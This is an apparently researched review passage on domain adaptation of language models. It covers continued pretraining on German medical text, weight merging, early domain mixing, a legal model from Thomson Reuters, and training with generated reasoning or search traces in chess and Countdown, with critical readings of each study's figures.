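Medical text is scarcer in German than in English, so a general model should gain more from extra German medical text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, built a corpus by filtering the German part of a large web collection. A general model labelled about 260,000 documents as medical or non-medical. The team trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on all 428 million documents. The classifier kept 7.3 million documents, containing 5.1 billion words.

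They trained three instruction-tuned models on this corpus for two passes and tested them on German versions of four medical question sets. The average accuracy came out as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points. The two smaller models gained well over that, but the larger model's gain of 1.6 points could easily be chance. Its score on the licensing-exam questions stayed at 68.8%.

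To measure what the medical filter contributed, the team trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, less than 1% of it medical. Its average rose from 59.1% to 61.7%, so nearly half of the medical copy's 5.8-point gain was possible without a medical corpus. On the licensing-exam questions, it scored slightly higher than the medical copy, 53.2% against 52.6%. The medical text helped most in college medicine, where the medical copy scored 68.2% against 61.9%, and in anatomy, where it scored 62.2% against 56.3%.

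One 24-billion-weight model is weak evidence that large models gain less because they already know more. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary evidence. Malaquias Junior and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text, and found that the advantage of specialising grew with model size. They measured how well the models predicted the right answers to multiple-choice questions, not accuracy, so the two results are hard to compare.

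### Sounding expert before knowing more

In the second German study, from November 2026, Doll and colleagues trained eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on 9.5 billion tokens of the German medical corpus and saved each model at 18 points during training. At every point they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They also gave the trained and original models 216 medical prompts and had GPT-5-mini pick the better free-text answer to each.

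To compare the speed of the two kinds of progress, they fitted a curve to each:

score = start + (limit − start) × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens and τ sets how quickly the curve flattens. The curve reaches 90% of its total gain when x = τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The median model reached that point after 1.7 billion tokens on preference and 3.5 billion on accuracy. A model that followed both median curves would have made only about 67% of its accuracy gain by the time it had made 90% of its preference gain.

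The evidence suggests that preference settles faster than accuracy, but it is not firm. Two of the eight accuracy curves were too flat to fit. In five of the other six models, preference settled before accuracy. The p-value was 0.06, so a pattern at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if the two speeds did not differ.

There is still good reason to expect it. Nearly every medical article gives the model practice at the field's tone, stock phrases and way of setting out an answer, while a particular drug threshold may appear in only a handful. In the dosing problem, a briefly trained model could learn to write "in view of the reduced renal clearance, a dose adjustment is indicated" long before it learned that the threshold is 60. A judge that favours professional-sounding answers would score that sentence highly whether or not the dose was right.

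Two further measurements fit this account. In GPT-5-mini's scores of the Qwen2.5 models' answers, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept rising to the end of training. The mixture of tokens in the models' answers, which can be measured without a judge, had completed 90% of its shift after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models finished clearly above their starting level, the same two that had the clearest gains in multiple-choice accuracy.

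None of this work tested multi-step reasoning. A developer who stopped training after two billion tokens because a judge liked the answers could have a model that sounds like a specialist but has little more knowledge than the original model.

### Forgetting, replay and merging

Raw text contains few requests followed by replies, so continued pretraining can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, as well as its arithmetic. Two common remedies are replay and merging. Replay mixes general text into the specialised corpus, so that training keeps exercising the old abilities. Merging blends the specialised weights with the original ones after training.

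Doll and colleagues merged their models by spherical linear interpolation. If a is a set of original weights, b the specialised version and θ the angle between them, the blend is

[sin((1 − t)θ) × a + sin(tθ) × b] / sin θ

Setting t to 0 gives the original weights, and setting it to 1 gives the specialised ones. When t is 0.5 and the angle is small, the result is almost a plain average. The team varied t by layer. In the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, the blend shifted broadly from the original weights in the first layers to the specialised ones in the last. In the feed-forward layers, it shifted in the opposite direction.

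The German version of GSM8K shows what happened to arithmetic, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, first study | 65.0 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first study | 58.2 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second study | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, second study | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, second study | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

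In the second study, continued pretraining lowered the scores of seven of the eight models, and merging brought six of the eight to or above their original level. According to the first study, the medical models consistently outperform their originals on general tests, but its figures for the 24-billion-weight model contradict this. That model lost eleven points in arithmetic and recovered only three, too large a loss for a gain of 1.6 points in medicine.

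The same unadapted Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2% in one study and 48.0% in the other, so the test set-up alone can shift a score by about ten points. Some of the apparent loss and recovery may reflect changes in how the models format answers more than changes in their arithmetic.

Merging also had side effects. The merged Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 before adaptation, and the smaller models became wordier. In head-to-head comparisons, merging raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against the unadapted Mistral-Small-24B from 9% to 31%, though it still lost most of the time. The merged Mistral-Small-24B lost to its unadapted version.

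### When to add the specialised text

Baek and colleagues argue that developers add domain text too late. They used three specialised collections of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry, music in symbolic notation, and mathematical proofs. They pretrained some one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general web text alone. For others, they drew up to 5% of the 200 billion tokens from one of the collections, repeating it about 33 times to reach the full 5%. They then fine-tuned every model on the collection, stopping when the loss on held-out text no longer fell.

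| Collection | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75-fold | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold | 23% |

The token saving is how much less pretraining early mixing needs than the ordinary method to reach the same loss after fine-tuning. For music, early mixing matched the ordinary model's best result with 1.75 times fewer tokens. The ordinary one-billion-weight model had a higher loss than the ordinary three-billion-weight one, and the last column shows what share of that difference early mixing removed. A figure above 100% means that the small model with early mixing beat the ordinary large one, which happened on proofs but not on music or chemistry. This is a narrower result than the paper's abstract suggests.

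Repeating domain text 33 times during pretraining does less harm than repeating it a few times during fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues found that fine-tuning began to overfit after roughly five passes, meaning that the model kept improving on the training text but got worse on held-out text. During pretraining, domain text makes up only a small part of each batch, and the general text around it discourages memorisation. A model that has already trained on text from the field also needs smaller changes during fine-tuning, so it forgets less.

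On the music collection, adding 10% general text during fine-tuning (replay) helped the ordinary model, but it still did considerably worse than the early-mixed model did without replay.

Too much repetition eventually does harm even when the text is diluted. The researchers describe the loss on held-out domain text after T pretraining tokens as the sum of two parts:

test loss = (A × T^b + C) + G × T^g

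The part in brackets is the training loss, which falls because b is negative. The last term is the gap between training and test loss, which grows because g is positive. A larger share of domain text makes the training loss fall faster and the gap grow faster. In the music experiments, a 10% share worked best for runs under about 30 billion tokens, and 2% to 5% at 200 billion. With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, mixing it in early could make the model worse in long runs. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better.

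The study comes from DatologyAI, which sells training-data curation and so has a commercial interest in persuading firms to rebuild their pretraining mixtures. The experiments look careful, but the comparison favours rebuilding in one respect. Both the small and the large model were trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas developers can download three-billion-weight models trained on trillions. Pretraining a smaller model from scratch to match one of those would cost far more than the study implies.

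Lower loss also does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Early mixing raised accuracy by up to six points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to four points on a music theory test, both in multiple-choice form. The MATH gain followed training on proofs, which are written reasoning, so we cannot infer from it how much extra facts alone would have helped.

### A legal model

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, first tried light fine-tuning. According to Lorica, who interviewed the company's chief technology officer, this improved performance on the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities. The company then turned to continued pretraining, and in August 2026 it launched a model called Thomson.

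The larger version starts from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model. Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, reports that the team first realigned the model with the company's values, then continued pretraining it on company content, then fine-tuned it with guidance from professionals, and finally used reinforcement learning to teach it to use tools such as Westlaw. The pretraining mixture contained 200 billion tokens. Lorica notes that teams taking this approach usually keep general data in the mixture to limit forgetting.

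The final training run cost about $450,000, or about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole project over two years, including staff and computing. According to the *Thomson technical report*, the technical team had no more than three dozen people and used at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at any one time. Hundreds of subject specialists also helped set training goals, write example questions and judge answers.

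The company's own tests suggest that the benefit depends on the setting. According to a summary of the technical report, *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, Thomson narrowly beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on completeness and factuality when the questions drew on the company's tax, legal and news content. On open web content, it trailed both by about 15 points in factuality. This seems inconsistent with the company's statement to reporters that Thomson was broadly competitive when all the models had only the web.

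Thomson Reuters claims that training produces gains that access to the right content does not. The claim may be true, but comparisons of finished models can't show which stage of training produced the gain. At the launch briefing, a company researcher credited a "big uplift" to training and practising with the company's own tools, as LawNext reported in *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM Trained on Westlaw* (2026). This description fits the reinforcement learning at least as well as the training on 200 billion tokens of text.

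Gillin reported that the results had not yet received extensive outside validation at launch, though the company had begun giving legal and AI academics access. The company also released the weights of a smaller version, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, for non-commercial research, so outsiders can compare it with the Qwen model it came from. In the company's legal assistant, Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the work, mostly reviewing large collections of documents, and general models from other companies do much of the rest.

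Thomson Reuters has used only about a tenth of its content so far, but its researchers told Gillin that the next step is to turn the most useful material into better training signals, not simply to add more.

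## What happens when the same domain text is used with and without written reasoning?

A model can learn more from the same text if a developer adds the reasoning that its author left out. A court opinion, for example, gives the decision and the main grounds for it, but seldom the arguments that the judge considered and dropped. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used a language model to reconstruct such reasoning, then trained models on the same passages with and without it.

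### Reconstructing an author's thoughts

The three researchers, from the Japanese company NEC, took 150,000 passages from a collection of scientific and mathematical web pages and another 150,000 from US court opinions, each at most 512 tokens long. They gave each passage to Gemma2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with nine billion weights, and prompted it to work out the goal of the text, what the author knew but did not state, and which approaches the author might have considered. The model then had to write the author's thoughts informally, with phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm" and a check near the end.

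In one legal passage, a court withholds details of two companies' bids because competitors could exploit them. The generated thoughts mention that a protective order covers such information, reject that argument as too generic, settle on the harm to competition, and look for exceptions to the order. If a case report gave our dosing patient's details, including his clearance and the halved dose, the same method could add the missing calculation before the dose.

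The thoughts came before the passage and increased the scientific (STEM) set from 36.8 to 85.8 million tokens and the legal set from 28.3 to 66.5 million. Ishibashi and colleagues trained a copy of the base model, Gemma2-9B, on each version of each set for six passes. These are the results on MMLU, in per cent:

| Training | STEM questions | Humanities | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
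| Legal text | 66.2 | 57.8 | 66.7 |
| Legal text with thoughts | 68.3 | 59.0 | 68.1 |
| STEM text | 67.0 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
| STEM text with thoughts | 69.4 | 60.5 | 69.1 |

The STEM text alone added 1.5 points overall, and the thoughts added another 1.8. The law text added 0.9 points, and the thoughts another 1.4. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so differences of this size are unlikely to come from the choice of questions, though a second training run might have produced somewhat different scores.

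Training on legal text with written thoughts raised the score on MMLU's STEM questions by 4.3 points, which Ishibashi and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning skills carry over between fields. But legal text without the thoughts raised the score by 2.2 points, and court opinions are unlikely to have taught the model much science, so about half of the gain must have a cause other than the written thoughts. The plain legal text added only 0.2 points on the humanities questions, even though MMLU includes law in that category.

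The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the questions into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on three of them was as follows:

| Training | Very easy | Medium | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.9 | 67.0 | 41.3 |
| Legal text | 82.4 | 66.1 | 44.6 |
| Legal text with thoughts | 82.9 | 68.1 | 52.5 |
| STEM text | 83.8 | 66.9 | 43.9 |
| STEM text with thoughts | 85.1 | 69.6 | 51.8 |

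Training on the thoughts raised scores by 7.9 points on the very hard questions in both fields, and by about one point on the very easy ones. We would expect this if the thoughts improved multi-step work, since very easy questions need little of it. The models trained on thoughts also wrote longer chains when the questions were harder.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning?

The thoughts more than doubled the number of training tokens. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore compared the models after equal numbers of tokens, and those trained on thoughts were still ahead. But the plain STEM model had processed only 221 million tokens after all six passes, and the model trained on thoughts reached that total during its third pass. So at equal tokens, the plain model was training on passages for the fifth or sixth time, while the other had trained on each of them two or three times. A fairer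 comparison would have used new passages for the extra tokens.

A bigger problem is that the thoughts came from Gemma2-9B-it, which already solved 81.2% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt. The base model solved 65.4% when its prompt contained one example with thoughts, and the model trained on STEM thoughts solved 76.3%. Training thus closed most of the gap with the teacher, as one would expect from ordinary distillation. With five attempts per problem, a model trained on thoughts solved 91.7% at least once, compared with 85.0% for the teacher, although the base model also improved a lot with more attempts.

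The thoughts also contain facts missing from the original text. The prompt included an instruction to supply formulas and definitions that the author had omitted. In one algebra example, the author calls a proof "immediate from the definitions" without giving them, and the thoughts include those definitions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra knowledge.

The MMLU prompts included two solved examples with thoughts, set off by the same markers as in the training data. This could have favoured the models that had seen those markers thousands of times. Results on GSM8K partly address this concern. The model trained on STEM thoughts beat the base model by 11.2 points with five ordinary worked examples in the prompt, about the same as the 10.9 points with the thought-style prompt. But this test left out the models trained on plain text, and the trained models' prompts still had the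 markers.

Finally, the experiment gave the plain text little chance to improve the model. It used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and only 36.8 million tokens, far less text than the 5.1 billion words of the German medical corpus. Gemma had also probably seen much of this public text before. So although the experiment is decent evidence that the thoughts help, it is only weak evidence that more specialised text would not.

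A strong teacher model does not seem to be essential. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), an earlier study of mathematical text, Ruan, Band and colleagues found that training on text with generated thoughts added gave 25.4% accuracy on MATH, compared with 5.7% for the same amount of raw text. They then repeatedly trained a one-billion-weight model on thoughts it had written for its own training text. The model improved for at least three rounds and clearly beat models trained on raw text.

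### Spending the tokens on new text instead

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft made a fairer comparison by giving both models the same number of training tokens. They pretrained two eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each of mathematical and educational web text. One trained on plain documents, while the other trained on documents that were each followed by an explanation written by Qwen3-8B, so its tokens covered only about a third as many documents. Both models then had the same fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

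| Test | Plain text | Text with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before fine-tuning | 19.2 | 50.1 |
| MATH, before fine-tuning | 9.1 | 21.8 |
| MMLU, before fine-tuning | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| MATH-500, after fine-tuning | 33.8 | 82.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), after fine-tuning | 27.7 | 45.2 |

The scoring program gave zero whenever it could not find an answer in the output, so some of the early gap may be due to format. Format is less likely to explain the gap after fine-tuning, when both models had been trained on the same 350,000 examples. In a second experiment, the researchers limited each model to 10 billion tokens of raw text and a budget of 40 billion training tokens. The plain model went through the text four times and its scores levelled off or rose slowly, while the other model's scores were still improving at the end of its single pass.

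The two models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the one trained with explanations needed more computing. Generating the explanations took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Training needs roughly six operations per weight per token, or 4.8 × 10²¹ operations for each model, which is about 11,000 hours on the same chips at 40% of their peak speed. With all the computing used for the model with explanations, Wang and colleagues could have trained the plain one on nearly three times as many tokens. They estimate that explanations cut the training tokens needed for a given base-model score by a factor of three, so by that measure the two methods need about the same amount of computing. But a developer can reuse the explanations for later models, and the estimate does not account for the much wider gap between the two models after fine-tuning.

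### An ablation in Chinese text correction

An ablation removes parts of a training recipe to find out what each contributes. *CSRP* (Tian, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports an ablation for a four-billion-weight model that corrects Chinese text. The model's continued pretraining used 5.9 million samples, four-fifths of them general text and the rest from collections of learners' errors and corrections. Supervised fine-tuning then used 269,000 sentences, with traces written by a stronger model, Qwen-Plus, and reinforcement learning with GRPO used another 67,000.

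The traces are short diagnoses. In one example, a writer misspells the word for "apple" with a character that means "flat". The trace classifies this as a spelling error, points out that the two characters look alike, and explains why the correction is right.

The main score, F0.5, combines precision (P), the share of the model's edits that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the errors that it fixes. It gives precision more weight:

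F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

| Training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.13 | 34.02 | 40.21 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 50.54 | 33.75 | 45.97 |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT without traces | 44.90 | 35.50 | 42.64 |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT with traces | 48.73 | 35.80 | 45.45 |
| The same, with the reinforcement learning data added to SFT | 52.20 | 36.00 | 47.21 |
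| All three stages | 57.17 | 35.60 | 50.99 |

With continued pretraining in place, the traces added 2.81 points. On a separate spelling test they added 4.27.

The contribution of continued pretraining is harder to determine, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the "SFT only" model had traces. The main discussion treats continued pretraining as the only difference between that model and the one that scored 45.45, which would mean it added 5.24 points. But an appendix describes the SFT-only model as lacking explicit reasoning. In that case, it should be compared with the model that scored 42.64, and continued pretraining added 2.43 points, slightly less than the traces did. Either way, continued pretraining provided practice at the task as well as background knowledge, because a fifth of its samples came from the learner collections.

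If the appendix is right, the table lacks a model fine-tuned on traces without continued pretraining. If the two contributions are additive, that model would score 40.21 + 2.81 = 43.02. A much higher score would suggest that traces can partly replace the extra text. If the main discussion is right, the table instead lacks a model with neither continued pretraining nor traces.

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 5.54 points, from 45.45 to 50.99, and the gain was similar without continued pretraining (5.76). Some of this came from the additional 67,000 sentences. When Tian and colleagues used those sentences for supervised fine-tuning instead, the score reached 47.21, which leaves 3.78 points for reinforcement learning itself. (The precision and recall in that row give 47.89, so one of the three figures must be wrong, and the true gain may be nearer 3.1.) Nearly all of the improvement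 was in precision. The reward penalised any change to a sentence that was already correct, so the model learned to leave more text alone. That is useful for proofreading, but it is little evidence of multi-step reasoning.

### Worked solutions without the full reasoning

Many fields have plenty of short worked solutions that show the main steps but skip the thinking between them. Next-chunk reasoning is a form of reinforcement learning that tries to make the model fill those gaps. The model sees the beginning of a text, writes some reasoning, predicts the next token or sentence, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the text. Suppose a case report lists our patient's age, weight and creatinine and then gives his clearance. A model that calculates 50 before predicting the number would earn the reward, even though nobody had written out the calculation for it.

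Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, compared this method with simply mixing short solutions and long traces in one round of fine-tuning. They collected 421,000 short human solutions from a website for competition mathematics and 152,000 long traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for problems from the same site. Every model started from the same 30-billion-weight Qwen base model and finished with the same reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The average scores on six sets of competition problems were:

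| Training before the final stage | Before final reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| Short solutions, then long traces | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Long traces, then next-token reasoning | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| Long traces, then next-sentence reasoning | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Short solutions and long traces mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Adding the short solutions raised the final score by 8.4 points when Tang and colleagues mixed them with the traces, but lowered it by 7.3 points when the model trained on them first. The later training on traces seems to have overwritten some of what the model had learned from the short solutions. On 100 problems from the short-solution set, the model trained on the mixture finished with 68.6% accuracy, and the model trained in two steps finished with 59.2%.

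Next-chunk reasoning came second and used over 60 times as much computing time as fine-tuning on the same solutions. One weakness is that much of a text can be predicted without reasoning. The next-token version used only the fifth of tokens that a model was least certain about, yet models still predicted about 48% of a sample of these correctly without reasoning. During training, the reasoning shrank into a few short templates. To test whether the slow method had simply covered too little of the text, Tang and colleagues added a next-chunk stage to the mixed model, which had already been trained on all of it. The final scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

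Anyone who had compared these models before the final stage would have rejected the best one. The mixed model sometimes skipped its reasoning, as the short solutions do, and formatted its answers inconsistently. Reinforcement learning quickly corrected this. (The two top rows have identical scores on three of the nine individual tests before the final stage. That is very unlikely for separately trained models, so some of those early figures may be copying errors.)

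*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* offers a theoretical reason why a mixture might recover so well. The paper studies parity, or whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones, using training data that mixes short and long demonstrations. Suppose a model answers directly 90% of the time and gets half of those answers right. The other 10% of the time, it writes out a running count and is always right. The long answers then make up 0.1 / 0.55, or 18%, of the correct ones. Training the model to reproduce its correct answers would raise the share of long answers from 10% to 18%, and a second round would raise it to 31%. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that this kind of training is efficient unless the share of long demonstrations shrinks exponentially as the row gets longer.

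Tang and colleagues tested only one mixing ratio and trained only on mathematics. They also did not train a model on short solutions alone, because they expected its output to be incoherent. The experiment therefore shows that adding domain text to reasoning traces can help a good deal, but not which of the two helps more by itself.

### Reasoning data during pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, mainly at Nvidia, introduced the reasoning much earlier, during pretraining. They trained eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only web pages, mathematics and code. For the others, questions with reasoned answers made up a fifth of the tokens. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the first model averaged 37.9% on eight tests, and the best of the others averaged 56.7%.

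Akter and colleagues doubled the ordinary model's fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. It scored 34.0% on the tests used at that stage, below the 37.3% of the weakest model with reasoning data in pretraining. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning in pretraining, but that claim is too strong. The other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. The fine-tuning set had 4.8 million examples of at most 32,000 tokens, so doubling it added no more than about 154 billion tokens and probably far fewer. The ordinary model might have caught up if it had been given an equal amount.

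That study also replaced general text with different material, whereas *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026), kept the text and inserted thoughts into it. The team used a larger model to add thoughts to web and mathematical documents. They trained Llama-3-8B on half of these documents, then used the other half for a version of next-chunk reasoning in which a language model judged the predictions. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model averaged 38% on five reasoning tests. The base model averaged 12% with the final stage alone, and a model first trained on the raw documents got less than half the full method's score.

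Next-chunk reasoning helped here, especially on competition problems, though it did not improve Tang and colleagues' mixed model. This may be because Tang's model had already been trained on nearly two billion tokens of long traces, while Llama had been trained only on the inserted thoughts and had more room to improve.

### The experiment that would separate the remedies

Ishibashi and colleagues tested text alone and text with thoughts, but not thoughts alone. Tang and colleagues tested traces alone and traces with text, but not text alone. A complete experiment needs all four combinations, with general text as filler so that every model gets the same number of tokens. For example, in millions of tokens:

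| | No traces | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| **No domain text** | 200 general | 100 general, 100 traces |
| **Domain text** | 100 general, 100 domain | 100 domain, 100 traces |

Comparing each single remedy with the top-left cell gives its separate effect. A further quantity measures how the two combine:

interaction = both − text only − traces only + neither

If domain text alone added 3 points and traces alone added 4, a combined gain of 7 would mean that the interaction was zero. A combined gain of 5 would give an interaction of −2, which would mean that the text and the traces partly supply the same thing. A combined gain of 10 would give +3, perhaps because the model needs the facts before it can use the procedure.

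The traces should contain as few new facts as possible. For dosing problems, the question could state the formula and the threshold, so that the trace supplies only the substitution, the arithmetic and the comparison. The teacher's influence also needs a control, such as having the same teacher paraphrase the general and domain text, so that all four models learn from its writing but only two learn from its reasoning. Every model should then get the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with tests before and after. Each of the four conditions needs several training runs.

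A second version would give every cell the same total compute. It would use the original text without paraphrases, count the compute used to generate traces towards the total for the cells that have them, and let the other cells use the same amount for further training. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, a model without traces would train on nearly three times as many tokens as one with them. The extra tokens should come from new domain text as far as possible.

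Which method works better could depend on whether they are compared at equal tokens or at equal cost. If traces worked better at equal tokens but extra text worked better at equal cost, a hospital with few records and plenty of computing time would do better to generate traces. Thomson Reuters, which has yet to use nine-tenths of its content, might do better to train on more of it.

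## Can a model trained only on domain data learn to reason from worked traces?

A model trained without general text can learn to write out a search through possibilities, at least in chess and number puzzles. Whether this helps it solve more problems depends on how many attempts it gets and what further training it receives.

The fullest evidence comes from the chess study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of human games from Lichess. The models' 81-token vocabulary describes only moves, so they can't draw on ways of explaining learned from ordinary language.

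The team then trained and tested the models on chess puzzles, which are positions with only one correct line of play. The prompt lists the moves that led to the position, and the model has to find each of the solver's moves. To prevent memorisation, the team removed from the corpus every game that reached a puzzle position.

### Turning a search tree into a trace

No human has written out thoughts about chess in these 81 tokens, so the team generated the traces with a 200-million-parameter model it had pretrained. For each puzzle, the model proposed eight first moves and played out about eight continuations from each, each about five moves long. A program discarded illegal moves and merged continuations that began the same way into a tree.

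Take a well-known beginner's trap. White's queen on h5 and bishop on c4 both aim at the pawn on f7, and Black has just overlooked the threat. Suppose the model samples four short continuations. Each move gives the piece, the square it leaves and the square it reaches, with x for a capture, + for check and # for checkmate:

```
Position, White to move
├─ Qh5xe5+
│  ├─ Nc6xe5
│  └─ Bf8e7
├─ Ng1f3
│  └─ Nf6xh5
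└─ Qh5xf7#
```

The program writes the tree out depth-first, which means that it follows one branch to its end before it starts the next. Every line begins again from the puzzle position, so the shared move appears twice. With a bar between lines, the trace is:

Qh5xe5+ Nc6xe5 | Qh5xe5+ Bf8e7 | Ng1f3 Nf6xh5 | Qh5xf7#

A chess engine such as Stockfish then picks the best of the sampled lines, here the checkmate, and the training example ends with that line as its answer. The trace doesn't include an evaluation of any line, so when the queen is captured, as happens twice here, the model has to work out that this is bad.

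Other traces do include such judgements. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model with 2.7 billion weights at Google DeepMind, also from scratch and only on game data. They fine-tuned it on search trees in which Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning after each move. The model played better chess when it wrote larger trees. The same weights produced the small and the large trees, so the improvement must come from the written search, not from additional training. In one position, the model's first choice was a weaker move, and it switched to the only winning one after writing out three lines.

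### Fine-tuning with and without traces

The chess team fine-tuned models of four sizes on the same puzzles in two ways, with the answer alone and with a trace before the answer. They measured pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in one attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in sixteen attempts.

| Model's weights | Better pass@1 | Effect on pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 50 million | Answer only | Answer-only training improves on the pretrained model |
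| 200 and 680 million | Answer only | Traces give the highest score, especially on hard puzzles |

Answer-only training raised pass@1 at every model size. Training on traces seems to have led the larger models to try a wider range of moves, but not to choose reliably among them.

The team offers two explanations. First, the model has to predict the opponent's replies in a trace as well as its own moves, and pass@1 rose when the team replaced the predicted replies with the correct ones. Second, the answer contributes very little to the loss. A trace with eight first moves, eight continuations of each, five moves per continuation and four tokens per move has about 1,280 tokens, whereas an answer with three of the solver's moves has 12.

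An oversight may have made the traces look worse than they are. The models had processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time in pretraining, and the team did not apply an adjustment that helps a model handle longer texts. Applying it improved the results, particularly for small models. The omission probably affected the examples with traces more, because they are much longer. However, the pass@16 comparison favours traces, because sixteen attempts with traces require far more computing than sixteen bare answers.

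### Searching for numbers

Experiments with the number game Countdown show how much this last point can matter. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, the player can work out 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, then 30 − 12 = 18.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models with 250 million weights from scratch on half a million of these puzzles. A model trained on complete searches, including the dead ends, solved 51.27% of new puzzles, even though only 57% of its example searches had found a solution. A model trained only on correct solutions solved 25.73%. However, the search model can try dozens of combinations in one response, while the other gets a single try.

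*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of model using equal computing at test time. The solution-only model could therefore make many short attempts at each puzzle, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. The models had 17 million weights and were also trained from scratch. The solution-only model now solved more Countdown puzzles, but the model trained on traces solved more hard Sudoku puzzles, which had about 60 empty cells.

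Qin and colleagues attribute the Countdown result partly to the traces. The model copied the search algorithm that had produced them, including its wasted steps, and making the model larger did not help. When the team left one step of each search out of the traces, so that the model had to do that step without writing it out, the model did about as well as the solution-only model. The Sudoku traces came from a much better algorithm, which solved 98% of its puzzles. The team also found that deeper searches benefit more from backtracking.

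Reinforcement learning then raised the model trained on traces to nearly 70% on Countdown, well above the 57% of the algorithm it had learned from. The solution-only model got much better at solving puzzles in one attempt, but its attempts became so alike that further ones added little. So even inefficient traces can be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. This may not hold for every model. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that a general language model adapted to chess got its strongest results from training on best moves alone.

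There is also some evidence that the internal activity of such models reflects whether a search is going well. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a tiny model, with 3 million weights, on a version of Countdown. The researchers could predict from the model's internal activity whether its final answer would be right, and the prediction became more accurate as the trace went on. But pushing that activity towards the pattern associated with correct answers did not consistently improve the answers.

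### What reinforcement learning added in chess

The chess team then used GRPO to further train the models that had been fine-tuned on traces, with eight attempts per puzzle. A correct solution earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The training set had 62,300 puzzles, 70% of them from the two easiest of five difficulty levels.

To find out what changed, the researchers sampled 128 traces per puzzle from a 50-million-weight model and calculated the probability of each legal move before and after. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three to begin with and became more likely. On harder puzzles, it became more common for a correct move to rise from a probability below 5% into the top three, but also for the model to grow more confident in a wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

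Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning only sharpens preferences that a model already has. In its simplest form, sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^α

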